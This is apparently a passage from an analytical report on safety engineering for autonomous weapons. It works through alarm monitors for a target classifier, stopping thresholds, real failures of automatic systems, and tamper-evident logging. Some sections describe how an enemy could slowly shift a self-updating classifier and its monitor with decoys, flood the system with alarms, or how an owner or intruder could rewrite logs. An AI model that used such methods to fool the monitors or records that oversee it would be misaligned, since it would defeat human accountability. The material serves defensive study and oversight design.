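| False alarms | 495 | 400 | 2,120 |
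| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 83% | 39% |
| Errors without an alarm | 5 | 100 | 640 |

In the middle column, five out of six alarms are real, so a crew that had learned to dismiss them would now be wrong most of the time. Unflagged labels are also less reliable, with one in 77 wrong, compared with about one in 1,900 at the old base.

The middle column is also optimistic, because it assumes that the terrain makes the classifier less accurate but doesn't affect the monitor. The last column uses a detection rate of 68% and a false alarm rate of 26.5% from the robot tests. These figures come from different experiments, so the column is only an illustration. With a monitor that weak, most alarms are false again, and 640 wrong labels trigger no alarm.

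A crew can't tell for certain from the alarms which of the three cases they are in, but the number of alarms gives a hint. The monitor raises 590 alarms per 10,000 objects in the first case, 2,300 in the second and 3,480 in the third. A sharp rise means something has changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the classifier or the monitor is at fault.

### Slow drift over many decisions

Changes can also be too gradual for any single score to trigger an alarm, even as the average score slowly rises. This can happen when leaves fall, a camera lens gets scratched, or the enemy repaints a few drones each week.

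Rao and colleagues detect small, lasting changes with a running total called CUSUM, which dates from 1954. They apply it within a single robot run, but it works equally well over thousands of tracks. Write zₜ for the latest score, μ for the normal average and k for a small allowance. The total S starts at zero, and each new score changes it to

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ − k).

Normal scores bring the total back towards zero, because the allowance is larger than their average excess. Scores that stay slightly high raise the total until it crosses a limit.

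Suppose the battery's uncertainty score normally averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and engineers set the allowance at 0.025 and the limit at 2. If the average rises to 0.25, no individual score will stand out, but each one adds 0.025 to the total on average, and the alarm sounds after about 80 tracks. If nothing has changed and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once in 300,000 tracks, or once in two and a half years. Real tracks often come in flocks and swarms, whose scores are not independent, so false alarms would be more frequent.

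CUSUM can only detect failures that raise the score it adds up. If the classifier becomes confidently wrong, the uncertainty score doesn't rise, and neither does the total. Rainey and colleagues make a related criticism of commercial tools that monitor drift in the data without taking the model into account, since some changes in the data are harmless.

The remedy is to check a sample of labels against the truth. Suppose staff pick 200 tracks at random each week and establish what each object was, using the same kinds of evidence as in the monitor-only trial. At an error rate of 1%, they should find about 2 mistakes. If they raise an alarm at 7 or more, they will get a false alarm less than once every 200 weeks on average. If the error rate rises to 5%, they have about an 87% chance of noticing in the first week. This method also catches mistakes the system makes with high confidence, but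 it takes days and needs evidence that may not exist in a war, such as evidence of what was inside a building struck behind enemy lines.

Such checks must continue as long as the system is in use. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence of robustness can go out of date when the data, model or conditions change.

### Systems that keep learning

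Drift is harder to handle when the classifier keeps learning in the field, and an enemy can exploit this. Areej points out in Homeland Security Newswire that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort what such a system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts.

Each update to the recognition network can also invalidate its monitor. A Mahalanobis distance relies on averages of the old network's activations, and the same image may produce different activations after retraining. A learned failure predictor also takes those activations as input, and a conformal threshold is calculated from the old network's scores. Engineers would have to recompute the averages and the threshold, and retrain the predictor, after every update.

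Letting the monitor update itself along with the classifier is risky. An enemy could fly decoys past the battery every day, each a little more like a civil aircraft than the last. If the classifier and the monitor both use the previous day's data as their baseline, neither will detect a large change on any given day, and after two months the battery may be labelling civil aircraft as hostile drones.

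A fixed set of test images guards against errors that build up over daily updates. Before each update takes effect, engineers run the new version on the same few thousand labeled images, including civil aircraft, and compare its mistakes with those of the original version. Comparing with the original shows the combined effect of the updates, even when each change is tiny. The test images must stay out of the training data and secret from the enemy. They also become outdated, so staff need to add new ones with labels that people have checked. For the battery, the simplest arrangement is to collect data in the field, retrain elsewhere, and install a new version only together with a recalibrated monitor.

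## When an automatic stop does more good than harm

Even with a good monitor, five out of six alarms can be false, because the classifier makes so few mistakes. If a module stopped the gun at every alarm, most of the stops would then be unnecessary. Stopping at every alarm can still be right if a wrong shot does much more harm than a missed one, but in other situations it would get people killed.

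### The stopping threshold

Suppose the fictional battery is about to fire when the monitor raises an alarm. Write p for the probability that the pipeline has failed and the shot is wrong, S for the cost of stopping a correct shot, and F for the cost of letting a wrong one proceed. If the module stops the gun, it does harm only when the shot was right, so the expected cost is (1 − p)S. If it lets the gun fire, the expected cost is pF. Stopping is better when

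pF > (1 − p)S,

which is the same as

p > S / (S + F).

Only the ratio of S to F matters, so someone has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but doesn't have to assign a value to a life.

An alarm that is right 16% of the time should stop the gun in some situations but not in others. On a quiet day, a wrong stop lets a camera drone get away, while a wrong shot may bring down a light aircraft. If the harm from a wrong shot (F) is 20 times the harm from a wrong stop (S), the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the module should stop the gun. When a cruise missile is heading for the barracks, a wrong stop may kill dozens of people. If S is then 5 times F, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so the module should let the gun fire.

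The table applies both ratios to the 590 alarms from the earlier example, of which 95 were real, as if every alarm concerned a shot.

| | Quiet day, F = 20S | Missile inbound, S = 5F |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 83% |
| Cost of stopping at every alarm | 495S | 495S, or 2,475F |
| Cost of never stopping | 95F, or 1,900S | 95F |
| Better choice | Stop | Fire |

The same reasoning gives the false alarm rate that a monitor needs before it may hold fire by itself. Write e for the share of labels that are wrong, D for the detection rate and A for the false alarm rate. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if

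A < D × e/(1 − e) × F/S.

With 1% of labels wrong and a detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate A must be below 19% on the quiet day and below 0.19% when the missile is inbound. The example monitor's rate of 5% meets the first limit but is 26 times the second. By the rule of thumb for monitor-only trials, showing that a monitor meets the second limit would take about 1,560 correct labels in a row without a false alarm, and those labels would have to come from conditions like those of a real attack.

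Each type of alarm should also have its own value of p. An alarm triggered by a disagreement between radar and camera might be right 60% of the time, and one triggered by a low confidence score 5% of the time. Using the average would lead to the wrong decision for both. The value also changes with the surroundings. When the army moved the battery to unfamiliar terrain, the share of real alarms rose to 82.6%, still just short of the 83.3% needed to justify stopping the gun under missile attack.

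### Who sets the costs

A wrongful stop can kill people on the base, and a wrongful shot can kill the passengers of a light aircraft or the crew of a friendly jet. A base commander who decided alone on the ratio for weighing these errors would probably give more weight to the people on the base. The laws of war require the commander to consider the civilians too, but they don't specify a ratio, just as they set no number for proportionality.

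Designers who leave the ratio out of the design still choose one implicitly. Having the module stop the gun whenever p exceeds 50% amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad, and having it never stop the gun amounts to treating a wrong shot as negligible.

Civilian regulators have an easier version of this problem. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, worked out how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could approve a system that takes control of a small plane to keep it from hitting the ground. They point out that any such safety system could cause harm, and they would accept a small risk that it causes a crash where there was no danger, as regulators already do for systems that keep airliners from colliding. In a small plane, the people the system might kill are mostly the people it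 protects, whereas a gun defending an air base could kill the passengers of a nearby light aircraft, who get no benefit from it.

It makes more sense for a senior commander to set a weapon's ratio in advance, with legal advice, than to leave it to the manufacturer or the crew. The manufacturer doesn't know what will be at stake on a given day, and the crew know but have only seconds to decide. The commander could approve a few settings, such as one for quiet days and one for missile attacks, and the crew could switch between them. The log should record who approved each setting and when the crew switched settings. The battery should return to the quiet setting automatically after a fixed time, because a crew might otherwise leave it on the attack setting for weeks.

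Officers' concern for their careers can distort these judgements. In November 2013 a malfunctioning drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off California, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. Claims Journal (2014) reported that a Navy investigation recommended administrative action against the captain and three crew members for not doing enough to stop the drone. An officer who remembers this case has a personal reason to give S a high value.

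Well-informed people may also disagree about the ratio of F to S. If some think F is twice S and others think it is ten times S, their thresholds are 33% and 9%. An alarm that is right 16% of the time falls between these thresholds, so if there is time, a person should decide whether to stop the system.

### The time left for a person

The threshold covers only the choice between stopping and firing, but the module can often hold the shot and ask the crew, who may have information the monitor lacks, such as that a friendly aircraft is due back. An automatic stop therefore has to meet a second condition: the crew must have less time than they need. In the earlier example they had just enough, because dealing with one alarm took 11 of their 12 seconds.

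| | The crew have enough time | The crew don't have enough time |
|---|---|---|
| p is above the threshold | Ask, and hold fire if nobody answers | Stop automatically |
| p is below the threshold | Ask, and fire at the last moment if nobody answers | Fire and log the alarm |

This also determines what a warning module should do by default when nobody answers an alarm. The default follows from p, S and F, so two alarms in the same minute can have different defaults. The crew would need to see on the screen which default applies to each alarm.

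### Why a weapon may have no safe state

Whether an automatic stop does more good than harm depends on what happens after the stop. Engineers look for a safe state, a condition in which the system causes no further harm. A printer is in a safe state when someone switches it off, but many machines that move have no safe state, or have one only in some places.

In July 2023 a technical glitch interrupted a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne, and as many as 440 attempted emergency landings in the river below. Almost 350 were lost, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Nobody was hurt. Landing is normally a sensible response to a fault, but these drones were over water. Standing still can also be dangerous. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat stalled during a US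 Navy test off California, and another ran into its side and vaulted over the deck while officials tried to fix the software.

The best time for an automatic stop is before launch, when a weapon usually has a safe state. A gun that doesn't fire hurts nobody, and the crew can fire a few seconds later if the alarm was false.

A missile in flight can't simply stop, because it has to come down somewhere, whole or in pieces. The fictional missile in the earlier example needed 600 metres to turn and an empty field within reach, which it would not have had over a city. Whether a missile in flight has a safe state therefore depends on its route, which planners choose before launch.

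S is so high because a defensive weapon under attack has no safe state: holding fire can also kill people. A second battery with its own sensors would lower S, and so would shelters that people on the base can reach in time. Either would do more to make automatic stops acceptable than a small improvement in the monitor.

### Graded responses

The module has more options than firing and shutting down.

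| Response | When it is possible | Cost if the shot was right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for another measurement | Before launch | About a second |
| Fire only with the crew's approval | Before launch | The crew's time on every shot |
| Withhold fire at one object | Before launch | That object may get through |
| Withhold all fire | Before launch | The base loses its defence |
| Divert to empty ground | In flight, while the missile can still turn | One missile, and the target survives |
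| Self-destruct | In flight | The same, and debris falls below |

Armed forces already use some ways to limit harm after a weapon has been fired. If a civilian walks into view, the operator of a laser-guided missile can move the laser spot to empty ground, and the missile follows it. The land version of the Phalanx gun fires shells that explode in the air if they miss, so that they don't fall on people.

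A milder response has its own threshold. Write C for what it costs when the shot was right and r for the share of wrong shots that it prevents. It is better than doing nothing when

p > C / (C + rF).

Suppose the cruise missile is inbound and S is again 5 times F. A one-second pause for the radar to take another measurement lets the missile through 1% of the time, so C is 1% of S, or 0.05F. If the new measurement reveals half of the wrong shots, the threshold for pausing is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. An alarm that is right 16% of the time exceeds this threshold, so the module should pause the gun, even though it should not stop it.

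An enemy could exploit automatic pauses by triggering one alarm after another to prolong the delay. Allowing only one pause per object would limit this, though a swarm could still cause many pauses at once.

### The F-16's record

Most public evidence about automatic stops comes from aircraft, cars, rockets and boats that were not choosing targets. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground, has the longest successful record.

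Warnings had not solved this problem. One of the developers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed even though the Air Force had added several systems. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 jets in 12 incidents since late 2014. This is its latest count but may date from around 2019, so the total is probably higher now. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions, adds that no F-16 had crashed this way in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system.

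The designers ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not interfering. The threshold seems to imply the opposite ranking, because a needless pull-up spoils one manoeuvre, while a missed one kills a pilot. If the harm from a missed pull-up (F) is 1,000 times the harm from a needless one (S), the system should intervene whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 0.1%. That would happen many times on every low-level flight.

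The harm from a false alarm goes beyond the spoiled manoeuvre. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one who did so out of annoyance would lose its protection on every later flight. LeClair and colleagues note that civilian operators often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too easily. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

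Waiting also makes the alarm more accurate. Auto GCAS pulls up only when a recovery will barely clear the ground. A pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would have pulled up by then, so p is close to 1. Waiting does almost no harm, because the jet can still recover. Edwards Air Force Base reports that test crews flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in 2010, and that engineers later adjusted the system to reduce needless recoveries further.

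No publicly available figure shows how often the system has pulled up for no reason in service. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may fly more aggressively if they believe the system will always save them. If so, it may have encouraged some of the dangers it saved them from.

Experience with automatic ground collision avoidance systems (Auto GCAS) has persuaded air forces to buy more of them. The US Navy will install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel signed a contract in December 2026 worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on its F-16s. Taiwan promised to fit all its F-16s by 2027 after a pilot disappeared over the sea in January 2026. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that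 139 of Taiwan's jets lacked the system. It might not have saved this pilot, who had reported a software problem and shown signs of disorientation.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

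The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any emergency response. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the operator was looking down. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded a warning. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

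The car was too close to stop by then, but it could have slowed down. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for the whole distance would have cut its speed from 43 miles an hour to below 20 at impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulated versions of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

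Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS both made their systems wait to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS calculates its wait from when recovery would become impossible. Uber's delay lasted one second regardless of distance, so it could use up all the time in which braking would have helped. A targeting module that always waited a second for confirmation would have the same fault whenever the object was already close.

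### Boeing's MCAS

MCAS was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed steep enough to risk a stall. It took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the jet hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines jet, and 157 people died.

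Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a fault but not which sensor had it. That didn't matter, because the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS. For MCAS, S was far larger than F, because a needless dive near the ground can kill everyone on board, whereas the pilots could usually deal with a steep angle themselves. The threshold was therefore close to 100%, and one sensor could never provide that much certainty.

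Boeing had underestimated S. It classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" instead of catastrophic because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds, but it had left MCAS out of their manual. LeClair and colleagues accept that a single failure of their collision avoidance system might also count as "major", but warn that it can easily become catastrophic without suitable alerts and procedures. Their design also sends commands through an ordinary autopilot, which limits turns and climbs to normal rates whatever the command.

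Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and it can no longer push harder than the pilots can pull. The limit on repetition is the easiest of these lessons to overlook in a weapon. If a module held fire again each time the crew overrode it, they would be struggling with it during an attack.

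### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course can hit a town. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each rocket's path and could blow it up by radio. Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system, which does this without a human command. Onboard computers compare the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and they fire explosive charges if the rocket exceeds one. SpaceX first relied on such a system in February 2017.

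People who stop a system by radio can also make mistakes. In May 2017, safety officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes into its flight because they had stopped receiving data from it. The rocket was working properly, but a contractor had set up equipment on the ground incorrectly. An automatic stop that relies on the rocket's own measurements of its position doesn't need that radio link.

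On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship lost several engines and then its steering. The onboard monitor detected the failure and sent the right command, and the charges detonated, but the explosion was too weak to break up such a large rocket quickly. The rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. If it had been heading for land, it could have travelled a long way in that time. SpaceX strengthened the system, which destroyed the upper stage as intended on the next flight in November.

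In January 2025 another Starship lost contact with the ground. SpaceX found that the ship's onboard safety system had still triggered, and the ship broke up about three minutes after the last signal. This is good evidence that a simple stop can work without a data link, which matters for weapons whose links may be jammed. But debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, where it reportedly damaged a car, and airliners had to change course.

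For a rocket, F is the death of people on the ground, and S is the loss of an expensive machine with nobody on board. Launch companies keep that ratio favourable by flying over the sea and asking ships and aircraft to stay away. Crewed rockets also need an escape system that carries the capsule clear before the charges fire. The system checks only limits on position and speed, so it never has to identify anything.

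### The drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor

On 23 June 2025 an unmanned US Navy boat capsized the boat that was towing it out of a harbour in California and threw the captain into the water. DefenseScoop first reported the incident in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A Navy spokesperson told the outlet that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

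Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes a more detailed account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The drone boat's engine was in neutral, its autonomy software was off, and a safety lock was supposed to keep the software off until the boats were well out at sea. An operator on the dock disabled the lock remotely by mistake. The software was set to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, so the drone sped away while still tied to the towboat. After the towboat capsized, the drone turned back towards it at high speed, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered between them to protect the man in the water. A third boat pulled him out, and the whole incident took three minutes.

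The rule about keeping 80 metres away was a safety function, but it made matters worse because nobody had allowed for a towline. The only stop function Manson describes is the lock, which an operator could remove with one message. The captain, the person closest to the danger, could not take control. Afterwards the developers added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and made the boats display which mode they are in.

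Reuters attributed the accident to human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software. This fits Manson's account if the wrong message started the trouble and the software then handled it badly. The Pentagon paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake did not work for the company.

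*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) uses the accident to argue for binding rules on autonomous weapons, describing a "rogue drone" that escaped human control. "Rogue" overstates what is known, since a human command set it off. But the case supports Hehir's concern about speed, because nobody could switch the boat off within three minutes.

### Conditions for a useful stop

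The stops that worked relied on quantities that instruments can measure well, such as height, position and speed, and they led somewhere safe.

| System | What the decision depended on | Where the action led |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Flight path and a map of the ground | A climb into open sky |
| Rocket termination | Position and speed against fixed limits | Debris, mostly over the sea |
| Uber's car | A label that kept changing | Braking, which came too late |
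| MCAS | One sensor | A dive |
| Drone boat | A lock that one message could remove | Nothing stopped the boat |

These are only five cases, and people chose to study most of them because something went badly wrong. They show how automatic stops fail, but not how often such stops succeed.

The gun battery's block on firing towards the runway meets both conditions. A limit on how far a missile may fly is almost as good if the ground below is empty. A stop based on doubts about a label is much less certain, because it depends on the kind of evidence that failed in Tempe. The low threshold makes up for this on a quiet day, but nothing does in a mass attack, so the module should then only warn, pause briefly or record, unless a second battery can take over.

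The crew also need an immediate override that the module can't undo. If two sensors that the module relies on disagree, it should normally disable its own stop function and alert the crew, as the revised MCAS does. The exception is when the disagreement itself indicates a bad target, such as a decoy that looks large on radar and small on camera. The designer has to decide for each pair of sensors whether a disagreement means a sensor fault or a bad target, and an enemy will try to trigger the wrong response.

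Testers should track the stop until it takes physical effect. On Starship's first flight, the software gave the command on time, so a test that ended with the command would have counted it as a success. For the battery, they would have to measure how long the gun takes to stop when firing at full rate, and how many shells it fires in that time. At 75 rounds a second, the rate of a modern Phalanx, a delay of a fifth of a second means 15 more shells.

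## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Suppose the fictional battery shoots down a light aircraft. The log contains an alarm from two seconds before the shot, but the crew say they never saw it. Investigators can't rely on that entry if somebody could have added it afterwards, or on the absence of an entry if somebody could have deleted one. They need a tamper-evident log, which lets them detect any later change.

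At most, software can detect tampering with a log. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* explains that no cryptographic method can stop somebody from deleting entries, and anyone with physical access to the recorder can destroy it. A sealed entry may also have been wrong when it was recorded.

### Four kinds of attacker

The right defence depends on who might tamper with the log and what they control.

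| Attacker | What they control | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who breaks in over a network | The recorder's software, from the break-in onwards | To hide the break-in |
| An insider with full access, such as a technician | The software, the storage and the current keys | To hide a mistake or blame a colleague |
| The owner | Everything, from the first day | To deny an unlawful strike |
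| An enemy who captures the device | The hardware, for as long as they like | To learn how the weapon picks targets, or to plant evidence |

Ma and Tsudik write in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that experienced attackers often target the logging system first, either to erase their traces or to frame an innocent person.

No method can protect entries made after attackers take control of the recorder, because they can make it write whatever they want. Designers can still protect earlier entries. This helps against outsiders, captors and most insiders, but not against an owner, who has controlled the recorder since before the first entry.

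### Linking the entries in a hash chain

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably if the data change at all. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. In a hash chain, the recorder hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. Each entry has a code number. The function adds this code to the previous hash, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

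| Entry | Code | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels track 381 a hostile drone | 381 | 596 | 596 |
| The monitor raises an alarm, later changed to "no alarm" | 204, later 205 | 923 | 530 |
| The gun fires at track 381 | 555 | 57 | 765 |

The second hash, for example, comes from (596 + 204)² = 640,000, which leaves a remainder of 923. Suppose an insider changes the second entry to "no alarm". The correct hash for that entry becomes 530, which doesn't match the 923 in the log. If the insider replaces 923 with 530, the third hash should then be 765, but the log still has 57. An investigator who had written down only the last hash, 57, could tell that something earlier had changed.

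The toy function has only 499 possible results, so a forger could soon find another entry that gives 923. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same one.

A chain protects each entry through the entries that follow it, so the last entry is unprotected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recorder for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of actions on their own. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the final entry.

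A worse weakness is that anyone who can write to the log can recalculate all the hashes after a change. The recorder in this test needed about 48 microseconds per entry, so an owner with the same software could rebuild all 10,000 entries in about half a second, and the new chain would look valid. To prevent this, either the calculation must require a secret that the forger lacks, or somebody else must already hold a copy of a hash.

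### Keys that change and disappear

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a kind of hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key. A fixed key would give little protection, because the recorder has to store it and an intruder would find it. The recorder instead replaces the key after every entry and erases the old one. An intruder who steals the current key then still can't alter earlier entries unnoticed, a property that Ma and Tsudik credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with defining first.

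Schneier and Kelsey's version works as follows:

1. Before the log starts, the recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a first key, A₀.
2. For entry number j, the recorder extends the hash chain and calculates a MAC of the newest hash with the key Aⱼ.
3. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after entry 80. The recorder holds key 81, from which the intruder can calculate all later keys. Getting back to key 80 would mean running the hash function in reverse, which nobody knows how to do. The trusted machine has A₀, so it can calculate every key and check every MAC. The protection depends on the recorder actually erasing old keys. If the intruder arrives before step 4, or recovers an old key from memory, they can also alter the entries under that key unnoticed.

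The checker also has to verify every MAC, even though each hash depends on all earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik show how an intruder can exploit a check of only the newest MAC. After breaking in at entry 80, the intruder changes entry 50, recalculates the hash chain from there and uses the stolen keys to make valid MACs from entry 81 onwards. The MACs on entries 50 to 80 are now wrong, but a checker who looks only at the last MAC will accept the log.

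An owner who has A₀ can still calculate every key and write a new log with valid MACs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting A₀ among n machines so that any m of them can reassemble it. An army could split the key the same way among itself, an ally and a court, so that none of them could forge the log alone.

The recorder can also use digital signatures instead of MACs. Only the holder of the private key can make signatures, but anyone can check them with the matching public key, so the checkers can't forge them. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) describes publicly verifiable schemes of this kind for small devices that can't be guarded in hostile surroundings. Whichever scheme the recorder uses, an owner who builds it could still secretly copy the first key at the factory.

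### When the newest entries disappear

Evolving keys don't prevent an intruder from cutting off the end of the log. The outsider who broke in after entry 80 could delete entries 71 to 80, which probably show the break-in. He couldn't write replacements without the missing keys, but a log cut off at entry 70 looks the same as one that never got any further. If the recorder kept running, the next entry's MAC would be made with key 81, which would reveal the gap. But a weapon often stops for good when it hits something or an enemy captures it, and then there is no later entry to reveal the deletion.

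In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the recorder writes a closing entry when it shuts down normally and then erases the last key. A missing closing entry may mean that someone deleted the end of the log, but a crash or an explosion can also prevent the recorder from writing one.

The recorder could also write an entry at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. Then, if investigators know from other evidence that the gun battery was running until 14:05, a log that ends at 14:03 is incomplete. Ma and Tsudik object that regular entries waste storage and computing time, since most logs record events that come at uneven intervals. That waste matters in a medical implant but matters little in a gun battery, where one extra 512-byte entry per second adds about 44 megabytes a day.

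In Ma and Tsudik's own remedy, the recorder merges each entry's authentication code into a single running code, then erases the entry's code and the previous running code. To pass off a log of 70 entries as complete, the intruder would need the running code from just after entry 70, which no longer exists. The intruder can keep all 80 entries or start a fresh log, but can't shorten the old one. But the running code is valid only for the whole log, so checking one entry means checking all of them. Keeping the separate codes as well would make it easy to check single entries, but an intruder could then combine the first 70 codes into a valid running code unless the scheme had extra protection.

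### Proving one entry without handing over the log

A court may need to know whether the log contained a particular alarm, and an army will not want to hand over a million secret entries to prove that it did. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof than a hash chain, which would require the court to follow the links from the alarm to a hash it trusts.

For a log of four entries, the recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together. It then hashes those two results into a single value, the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the army gives the court entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The court hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and compares the final value with the root. If somebody had altered entry 3, the two values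 would differ.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs a proof of about log₂ n hashes. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a log of this kind with 80 million events. Its proofs took about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. One processor core handled 1,750 events a second, far more than a single battery would produce if it logged labels, alarms and approvals.

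The court learns nothing from the other hashes as long as it can't guess what they stand for. If an entry could only be "alarm" or "no alarm", anyone could hash both and see which one matched. The recorder can prevent this by adding a random number to every entry before hashing it.

### An owner with two histories

A membership proof shows only that an entry belongs to the log with a particular root hash. An army could publish one root hash on Monday, rewrite the log overnight and publish another on Tuesday, and the entries in each version would still match that version's root hash. Crosby and Wallach therefore add a consistency proof, which shows that the newer log contains every entry in the older one, unchanged and in the same order.

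Suppose an auditor has the root of a log with three entries and the root of the same log after it has grown to seven. The owner supplies five hashes, one each for entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor can rebuild the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match, the auditor has established that the first three entries are the same in both logs without reading any of them.

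This technique already works on a large scale on the internet. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and public logs record the certificates so that anyone can notice a false one. The Certificate Transparency standard from the IETF, which sets internet standards, includes both kinds of proof. A client can request proof that a log contains a certificate, or that two of the log's signed roots are consistent.

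Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it, and their design needs at least one auditor whom the owner can't corrupt. The auditors also have to compare the histories they are shown, because an owner could show one history to a parliamentary committee and another to an ally, each with valid proofs.

Witnesses are one way to prevent this. A witness is an independent body that signs a new root only after checking that the root extends the last one the witness signed. Suppose there are three witnesses, and auditors accept a root only if at least two have signed it. For two conflicting roots to be accepted, at least one witness would have to sign both. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses witnesses in a system for recording what AI agents do.

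### Putting the root out of the owner's reach

Anchoring means depositing a root somewhere the log's owner can't change it. If the owner later rewrites any entry under that root, the recomputed root won't match the deposited one. A root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the entries.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, every 100 entries form a Merkle tree. Write Mₜ for the root of the latest tree and Rₜ for the value the recorder deposits. Then

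Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁).

Because each deposit includes the previous one, an owner who removes a whole batch of entries leaves a visible break. The researchers also created ten false histories that each branched off from the real one. Each was internally consistent, so the chain and the trees alone revealed none of them, but comparing them with the deposited values revealed all ten.

The paper compares the places where an owner could deposit a root.

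| Where the root goes | Whom the checker has to trust | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The owner | The owner |
| Into a file signed by the owner | Whoever holds the signing key | Anyone with the public key |
| To a public log like those for certificates | The operator of the log | Anyone with a proof |
| To a timestamping authority, which signs the root with the time | The authority | Anyone with its certificate |
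| Onto a public blockchain | The network as a whole | Anyone with a proof |

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain but consider it worthwhile mainly when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral body. They didn't test the alternatives. Using assumed fees for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An army and its allies could agree on a timestamping authority before a war, which would be simpler than using a blockchain.

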